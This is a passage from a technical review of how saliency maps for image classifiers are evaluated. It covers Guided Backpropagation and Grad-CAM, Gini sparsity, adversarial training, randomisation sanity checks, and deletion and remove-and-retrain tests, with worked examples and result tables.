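Nie and colleagues start with a small convolutional network with random weights, in which each filter covers one small patch of the image at a time. The forward condition keeps only the filters with a positive output for a patch, and these all partly match the patch's pattern. Averaging many of them cancels their random differences and leaves the pattern. The backward condition removes every negative weight between the filters and the score, so nothing in the average cancels the pattern. Reassembling the patches gives the original image. Nie and colleagues proved that, as the number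 of filters grows, the Guided Backpropagation map approaches the input, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

The other two rules each lack one of the conditions. The gradient keeps the filters that responded but multiplies them by weights of both signs, so the patterns cancel and noise remains. A DeconvNet uses only positive signals but includes the filters that did not respond, which also produces noise. With max-pooling, the DeconvNet redraws the image too, because the pooling tends to select the filters that responded.

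Small filters also help, because it takes fewer filters to reproduce a small patch than a large one. Guided Backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat in a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, but gave noise in a network where every hidden unit took the whole image as input. Even 70,000 such units, on a smaller version of the image, gave a worse picture than 64 local filters.

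In a trained network, the reconstruction is only partial. The first filters typically respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later layers remove more. The remainder looks like a careful selection of the object's features. Nie and colleagues argue that this selection barely depends on the class, because the modified gradients of different units in the first fully connected layer of the VGG-16 network are almost the same.

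They tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by making maps for two randomly chosen classes and measuring the distance between the maps. The distance was much larger for gradient maps than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet maps. They also made imperceptible changes to a picture of a panda until the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

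This is strong evidence against reading a Guided Backpropagation map as the reason for a particular label. It is weaker evidence in favour of the gradient map, because two maps of pure noise would also differ greatly. Nie and colleagues found that gradient maps differed strongly between classes even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that gradient maps highlight much the same foreground object whichever unit they start from. These findings can both be true if the speckle changes from class to class while the area it covers stays the same.

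### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level speckle by stopping the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. That layer holds a set of feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the map for class c in two steps:

αₖ = average over positions (i, j) of ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ),

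where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map. The weight αₖ shows how much the score rises, on average, when feature k gets stronger. The final ReLU removes positions where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well.

Grad-CAM estimates how much the features at each position contribute to the score. It is closer to gradient × input, applied to a late layer, than to a map of sensitivity. But averaging the gradients can mislead. For example, if a feature map has values 0 and 4 at two positions, and the derivatives of the score there are 1 and 0, the average derivative is 0.5. Grad-CAM then gives (0, 2) and highlights the second position, where a small change to the feature would not affect the score. This can't happen in networks that average each feature map and feed the averages straight into the class scores, because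 the derivative is then the same at every position.

In VGG-16, the grid is 14 by 14, so each value covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The map looks smooth because software enlarges the grid by blending neighbouring values, regardless of how smoothly the network responds to pixels. Units in a late layer also receive input from an area much larger than their own square, so the pixels beneath a bright square were not necessarily responsible.

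How Grad-CAM ranks against other methods depends on the task. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM and gradient maps to draw boxes around objects, with the same VGG-16 network for both, so differences in classification could not affect the comparison. With five guesses allowed, the localization error was 46.4% for Grad-CAM and 51.5% for gradient maps processed with GrabCut, a segmentation algorithm. But in the CLEVR-XAI test, Grad-CAM and DeconvNet were by far the worst methods.

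To get fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. For the class "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes and leaves out a dog in the same picture. They take the stripes to be important for recognising this kind of cat. But if Nie and colleagues are right, the stripes would appear even if the network didn't use them, because they are strong edges in the part of the photograph that Grad-CAM selected for the cat.

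### Measuring sparsity

A sparse map has most of its brightness in a few pixels, which makes it easier to read. The definition of a gradient map doesn't require it to be sparse. A pixel's derivative is zero only if no active path connects it to the score or if the contributions of its paths cancel exactly, and both are unlikely for most pixels in a large network. A dense map can be correct, since a network may depend slightly on every part of an image.

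The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly the values are spread. Take the absolute values of a map with d pixels and sort them from smallest, a₁, to largest, a_d. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼ) × (d − k + ½)/d.

If all pixels are equal, G is 0. If all but one pixel are zero, G is 1 − 1/d, which is 0.67 for three pixels and almost 1 for a photograph. For the gradient map (2, 3, 1), the sorted values are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the total, and the factors are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The products add up to 14/36, so G = 1 − 28/36 = 0.22.

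The table gives the index for four methods on the three-pixel network at x = (3, 1, 0.5), with σ = 0.5 for the two that add noise:

| Method | What it measures | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | slope at the image | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | average slope nearby | 2.00 | 2.76 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| VarGrad | variation of the slope nearby | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
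| Guided Backpropagation | signals that stay positive on the way back | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

The gradient map has the lowest score and is the only one that gives the correct slopes at this image. Guided Backpropagation has the highest score because it drops x₃, a pixel that the network's output depends on.

Researchers can also easily raise the index without learning anything about the network. Squaring the gradient map's values gives (4, 9, 1) and raises the score to 0.38 without changing the pixels' ranking. Setting all but the brightest 5% of pixels to zero produces a Gini index of at least 0.95 for any map, even one made of random numbers. Comparisons of sparsity are therefore meaningful only if researchers process all the maps in the same way before measuring it.

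### Changing the network instead of the map

Changing the network itself can also make the gradient map cleaner. In adversarial training, engineers search for the small change to each training image that increases the error most, and then train the network on the altered image. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than ε.

A linear score shows why adversarial training can lead to sparse maps. The worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of ε Σ|wᵢ|. Training against such changes therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push small weights to zero. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Chalasani and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in neural networks, where adversarial training raised the Gini index of the maps.

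The maps also come to look more like the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this by how closely the gradient aligns with the image. For a linear classifier with score wᵀx and a boundary at zero, the gradient is w, and the smallest change that alters the label has length |wᵀx|/‖w‖. This distance is larger when w is closer to parallel with x, so robustness and resemblance to the image go together. For the image (3, 4), the weights (3, 4) give a distance of 5, while the weights (4, −2) give only 0.9. They found that the connection was stronger in neural networks that were closer to linear.

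Etmann and colleagues treat resemblance to the image as a sign that a map is interpretable, whereas Nie and colleagues treat it as a reason to distrust the map. A robust network's map contains that network's true derivatives, while Guided Backpropagation alters them. Even so, a map that resembles the photograph does not necessarily explain the decision better. Srinivas and Fleuret's density hypothesis may also explain the resemblance.

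*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, an added step blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the originals. The study compares three versions of each network on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. These are the results for gradient maps:

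| Data and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
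| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Instability here means the largest relative change in the map per unit of change in the class scores, among small alterations to the image that keep the label the same. Adversarial training increased it on all three data sets. Gaussian smoothing reversed much of this increase on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and the maps remained less stable than those of ordinary networks. Using a median filter instead made the maps more stable than those of ordinary networks on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette. When the image was altered with random noise, however, adversarially trained networks had more stable maps than ordinary ones,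 and smoothing improved stability further.

Sparsity increased a lot for the two sets of small images but only slightly for ImageNette, whose pictures are closest to ordinary photographs. The smaller gain may be due to weaker training, because each pixel was allowed to change by only 1/255 for ImageNette, compared with 0.1 for the other two.

### Did the explanation improve, or did the model change?

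The model certainly changed, since its error rate on ImageNette rose from about 4% to 33%. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also cites a finding by Zhang and Zhu that robust networks rely more on shape, which suggests that they use different evidence. Each gradient map is correct for its own network, so the sparse map is not a cleaner view of what the ordinary network was doing. Anyone explaining a network already in use can't substitute a more robust network's map without showing that the two networks rely on the same pixels.

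But if someone is willing to use the robust network itself, despite its lower accuracy, the map describes the network that makes the decisions, and any improvement is real. It is less clear whether the map is also more faithful. The researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far each network's output fell, with a larger fall counting as better. For gradient maps, the ordinary, adversarial and smoothed networks scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10, and 0.13, 0.13 and 0.19 on ImageNette. Only the smoothed network on ImageNette showed much of a gain. The test also used only images that all three networks had classified correctly, which leaves out the cases where the robust networks did worse.

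People found the new maps easier to understand. The researchers showed maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, without telling them which network had produced which map. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The ordinary networks' maps scored 2.08, the adversarially trained networks' 2.99 and the smoothed networks' 3.33. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's.

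The students also rated how much they trusted the classification after seeing the map. Trust rose from 2.02 for the ordinary networks to 3.14 for the smoothed ones, although the smoothed networks were less accurate on these data sets (about 80%, compared with about 90%).

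## Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when someone erases that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some widely used methods failed them.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the weight test, the researchers compute a map from a trained network, replace the trained weights with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same photograph. If the two maps look alike, the method can't help anyone find a fault in the trained network, because it produces much the same map for an untrained one.

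They ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They started at the class scores and worked down towards the pixels, randomising one more block of layers each time, until the whole network was random. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, to see which layers a map depends on. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing.

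In the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks until they gave the assigned label for over 95% of the training images. These networks could only memorise their examples, and they did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, it can't be explaining how images relate to their true labels, such as how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis. The researchers ran this test only on the two sets of small images.

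Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of brightness
- Spearman rank correlation with the signs kept
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches
- the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels

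Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. To check that unrelated maps score close to 0, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs to random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of 0.

### Which methods passed?

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because they changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps for Inception v3 hardly changed even when every weight was random. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained network and from a copy with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. This is expected, since Nie and colleagues had proved that Guided Backpropagation partly redraws the image.

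Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, so the conclusion that it passed must be based on the other comparisons.

For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the maps' values. The maps for one photograph of a bird still showed its outline after several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

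### What the input contributes to the map

Both of these methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the photograph is a factor in the map whatever the network has learned. If the gradient is random, the product is the photograph with each pixel value multiplied by a random number, and taking absolute values removes the random signs.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo's team, worked out how much this matters for MNIST. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, so with a black baseline their attributions are zero for every network. Shared zeros raise the rank correlation between two maps even if the remaining values are unrelated. If two lists have zeros in the same half of their positions and random positive numbers elsewhere, their rank correlation is above 0.8. With shared zeros in 80% of positions, it is about 0.98.

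When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off at about 0.4. It couldn't go much lower, because two random vectors multiplied by the same digit have an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero. The sum of the attributions also shrank towards zero, as completeness requires when the class score drops that far.

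They do not claim that this makes Integrated Gradients trustworthy, and they accept that people look at the picture rather than the numbers. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out the multiplication by the input. On an Inception network, this almost halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. They advise users to compare maps made with and without the multiplication to see how much of the structure comes from the photograph.

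### Edges without any learning

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using training data or a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps from Inception v3 and found that the two closely resembled each other, particularly for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. People expect a bird classifier to use a bird's outline, so they can easily mistake highlighted edges for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

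They also showed how edges can get into a map through the architecture alone. Take a network that convolves a grey image x with a single filter w of 3 by 3 random weights, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ).

Each pixel away from the border affects nine of these ReLUs, so its derivative is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1,

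where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. The nine weights are the same everywhere in the image. The derivative can therefore differ between two pixels only if different ReLUs are on around them.

In a flat region, whether bright or dark, the filter's output is the pixel value times the sum of the weights, so all the ReLUs there are in the same state and all the pixels get the same derivative. Near an edge, some ReLUs may switch state, which changes the derivative.

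A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Suppose that the row drops from 5 to 1 in the middle and continues unchanged at both ends. Here are the gradient maps for two filters of three weights, chosen arbitrarily:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map with weights (−2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map with weights (2, −3, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

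Neither filter has learned anything, but both maps are brightest at the boundary. (A filter with only positive weights would show no edge, because every ReLU would stay on.)

This derivation concerns the plain gradient, which passed the tests on deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply when layers are stacked. In a deep network, shattered gradients may hide the edges under speckle. The gradient map could then contain the same unlearned outline and still look very different after randomisation.

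### What if the right map is the same for both networks?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the weight test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit for the same reason. The two maps would then be alike even if the method described both networks accurately. The problem is milder for ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object.

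To fix this, they designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they took half the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify what was added, if anything, and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. They also paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to label each pair by whichever picture came from a chosen group of five classes. This network was right about 77% of the time.

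Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed all of these tasks. On the paired pictures, the maps from the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso, while those from a random network highlighted both pictures. This evidence comes from comparing example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. Still, the espresso result is hard to explain if Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. It fits Nie and colleagues' observation that a trained network filters out parts of the picture during the reconstruction.

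Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a useful map must depend on the model. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods, because Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both pass it on a suitable task.

The result of the weight test depends on the network as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored each combination of network and method by how visibly its maps changed, using 15 detections. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Integrated Gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same networks.

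Guided Backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs. The method differs from ordinary backpropagation only at ReLUs, so it was computing the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM between maps, even though the pattern shifted position. A result for Guided Backpropagation on one architecture therefore can't be assumed to hold on another.

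### Noise gets an excellent score

Researchers soon began to use the weight test to rank methods, treating a larger change in the map as a sign of a better method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to this practice. For two patches A and B, SSIM is the product of two factors:

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

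where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is 0 and the factor on the right is close to 0. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, none can have a lower expected SSIM than maps with zero covariance. They proved the same for rank correlation. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would get the best possible score.

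Noise alone can lower the correlation between the trained and random maps. Suppose that each map is a fixed outline of the photograph plus noise that changes with the weights. If the outline makes up half of the map's variance, the correlation is 0.5. If it makes up a tenth, the correlation is 0.1. The noisier method appears to depend far more on what the network has learned, even though neither method's maps reflect any learning. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success in the test.

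Binder and colleagues noticed the problem because another kind of test gave the opposite ranking. When they covered highlighted regions with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation predicted the drop in the network's output better than the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients did.

### Random layers on top of trained ones

Starting the randomisation at the top creates a further difficulty. After a few steps, the network has random upper layers but still has trained lower layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so an accurate map should leave that pixel dark before and after the change. In a VGG-16 network with random layers from the 12th upwards, Binder and colleagues found that the surface of a lake remained unimportant and the outline of a fish remained important.

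Large signals also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups of units in the last trained layer are the same size, and every value in the strong group is at least five times every value in the weak one. The next unit multiplies each value by a random weight drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, then adds up the results. If the strong group's total is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 6%, by a theorem of Binder and colleagues. A bright region in the trained layers' output will therefore usually remain bright in the map.

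Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry a signal around the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The network still computed much the same thing, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

These arguments explain why an accurate method can produce a map somewhat similar to the original after partial randomisation, but not why Guided Backpropagation still produced almost the same map after all 17 steps, when Inception v3 had no trained layers left.

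Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation affects the map. They accept Adebayo and colleagues' principle that if changing the parameters changes the model's behaviour, it should also change the explanation.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two replacements. In the smooth version, they compute maps for 50 noisy copies of the image before and after randomisation, and compare the averages. They also randomise from the bottom layer upwards, which destroys the trained features at the start. If the noise in the outline example were independent in every copy, averaging would raise the noisier method's correlation from 0.1 to about 0.85 and reveal the outline.

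The effect in real networks was much smaller but in the same direction. Gradient maps and SmoothGrad became more similar after randomisation, while Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

The efficient version makes no direct comparison between the maps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disorderly the map becomes:

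score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

The entropy is calculated from a histogram of the map's values. It is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly over many. A random network should give a less informative map, so Hedström and colleagues expect a good method to have a positive score. Random attributions have the same entropy before and after the network is randomized, so they should score close to zero, whereas comparing the maps with SSIM makes them look good.

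However, a histogram does not record where the values are. If randomisation moved every bright pixel to a different part of the image, the entropy would be unchanged and the method would score zero, even though its map depended heavily on the weights.

Under the efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. No method ranked first across the four combinations of network and data set, and in some of them Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of relevance propagation ranked slightly below random attributions. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass if the test is only whether the weights have any effect.

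They also measured how reliable each test was by checking whether its scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. One of the two new versions scored higher in all 16 comparisons, but often by less than the variation between runs, and the highest score was 0.74. A ranking from any of the three tests is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

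### How researchers use the test now

The test has become routine, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the standard measures of whether an explanation matches its model. The versions in use differ widely. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and computes one minus the absolute correlation of the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, and treats the result as a complementary check because of Binder and colleagues' objections. A method could easily pass one version and do badly on the other.

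The choice of similarity measure can determine whether a map passes the randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the parameters of an image classifier that produces its own maps. The old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would count as a clear failure. By two other measures, the maps had little in common. The most highlighted tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10, and the rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three pixels in opposite orders.

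In *FedXCrop* (2026), Saini and Manikandan tested a crop disease classifier and found that SmoothGrad's maps depended substantially on the image's structure rather than on what the classifier had learned. We would expect this if averaging removes the speckle and leaves the outline. But Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies here, because each photograph in the data set shows a leaf on a uniform background.

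*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the paths that the backward calculation takes through the network, rather than the maps themselves. This separates trained from randomised networks even when their maps look alike. The comparison is informative about the calculation, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the map.

### What a pass and a fail license

A pass shows that the map is not a function of the image alone. It does not show that the map highlights the pixels that matter most to the score. A map that reverses the gradient map's brightness order, so that the pixels with the smallest derivatives are brightest, has exactly the same rank correlation after randomisation. It therefore passes whenever the gradient map does, even though it highlights the pixels to which the score is least sensitive. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) thus infers more than a pass shows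 when it takes low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient.

A small change can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input by comparing the gradients for all the classes and setting some pixels to zero, based on the idea that the labels should compete for each pixel. The modified maps pass the checks and may well be better, but passing alone doesn't establish that they are.

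*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares trained networks that plan delivery routes with versions that have random weights. The study disturbs the location with the highest attribution and counts how often each network changes its next move. For one type of network, the trained version changed its move only about 1.7 times as often as the random one, so part of what the map identified came from the architecture.

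A failed test is more informative, provided that the similarity doesn't come from shared zeros, missing signs, an unsuitable measure or trained layers left in place. It then shows that, for this architecture and this kind of image, the map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. It doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights in every case, as the espresso and baboon examples show. But a doctor looking at the two Guided Backpropagation maps of a child's bones could not tell which came from the trained network. Even if the map highlights the right bones, it gives the doctor no reason to think that the trained network relied on them.

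## Does the network rely on the pixels that the map highlights?

A map can pass the randomisation tests and still highlight pixels that the network doesn't need. Researchers check for this by removing the highlighted pixels and running the network again. If the score barely changes, the network doesn't need them. Choosing what to put in their place is hard, because most networks have no way to represent a missing pixel.

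### Covering part of the image

In a test called occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network labelled the picture "tennis ball" instead.

They also recorded which feature in the last convolutional layer was most active. In a picture of a car, that feature responded to the lettering, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most. In a picture of a dog with several people, the most active feature responded to faces, but the classification depended on the dog. The network's decision therefore does not always depend on its most active feature.

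Occlusion removes one patch at a time, so it can miss redundant evidence, just as single derivatives do.

### Removing pixels in order

A saliency map ranks all the pixels, and a fuller test removes them in that order. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an earlier test called pixel flipping from black-and-white images to colour photographs. They took the 9 by 9 pixel square that the map ranked highest, filled it with random colours, ran the network, and moved on to the next square. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image. Their measure is the average drop in the output f:

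AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 0 to L,

where xₖ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements. A higher value is better.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) continue removing pixels until none are left and plot the probability of the class against the fraction removed, which gives the deletion curve. A smaller area under this curve is better, because it means the probability falls early. For the insertion curve, they add pixels to a blurred copy of the photograph, starting with the highest-ranked, and a larger area is better.

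We can use the three-pixel network from earlier as an example, with its class score in place of a probability. The image is (3, 1, 0.5), and removing a pixel means setting it to 0. The gradient map is (2, 3, 1), so we remove x₂ first. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives (6, −2.33, −0.17), so we remove x₁ first and x₂ last.

| Ranking | Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area under the curve | AOPC |
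|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | x₂, x₁, x₃ | 3.5, 6, 0, 0 | 2.58 | 1.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 3.5, −0.5, 0, 0 | 0.42 | 2.75 |

The gradient map does badly here although all its values are correct. The score is most sensitive to x₂, but x₂ was lowering the score, so removing it raises the score to 6. Deletion measures the effect of one large change, from the current value to black, and Integrated Gradients is designed to account for the same effect.

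Samek and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks. They tested 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and compared each map's order of removal with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three, followed by DeconvNet, with the gradient map last. The gradient map beat the random order on scenes from MIT Places, at least for the first removals, but did worse than the random order on scenes from SUN397, even though the network was the same. Samek and colleagues suggest that, because this network had learned from MIT Places, its slopes were less meaningful on unfamiliar photographs. They also point out that following a gradient means changing the pixels in one particular direction, whereas their test measures which regions matter when the pixels change in any way.

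In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison on the ResNet-50 network, their own method, RISE, did better than Grad-CAM on both tests. RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.677 (higher is better). However, RISE's random masking closely resembles the deletion test, so that test may favor RISE.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps score better on the deletion curve, while more spread-out maps score better on the insertion curve because their secondary details help to rebuild the object. Its HSIC method scored best on deletion, and RISE scored best on insertion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because it starts from the actual photograph, while insertion starts from an image very different from it.

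### An image with holes is unlike the training data

The probability may fall because the network has lost evidence it needed, or only because the altered image is unusual. Altering the image can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the pixels added to a plain background form an oval, the network may confidently classify the image as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion curve from a blurred photograph. Blurring doesn't work well for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

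Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

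### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the map scores. For comparison, they also remove pixels chosen at random or by a simple edge detector. The test takes a lot of computation, since they made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each.

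These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels from ImageNet, from Birdsnap (bird species) and from Food 101 (dishes):

| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random choice | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
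| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients did less damage than removing pixels at random. But these gradients kept their signs, so removing the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative derivatives, to which the score may be very sensitive. The result is therefore weaker evidence that gradient maps are no better than chance than people often take it to be. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, the result was slightly better than random. This is a fairer test of the map of Simonyan and colleagues, which uses absolute values, but the result is still poor.

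Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random choice, and often worse than a single gradient. The two methods at the bottom of the table did far better than everything else. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels, but they leave open why the two methods succeed. VarGrad did best on two of the data sets, but it gives zero everywhere for a linear classifier, so it doesn't measure reliance in general.

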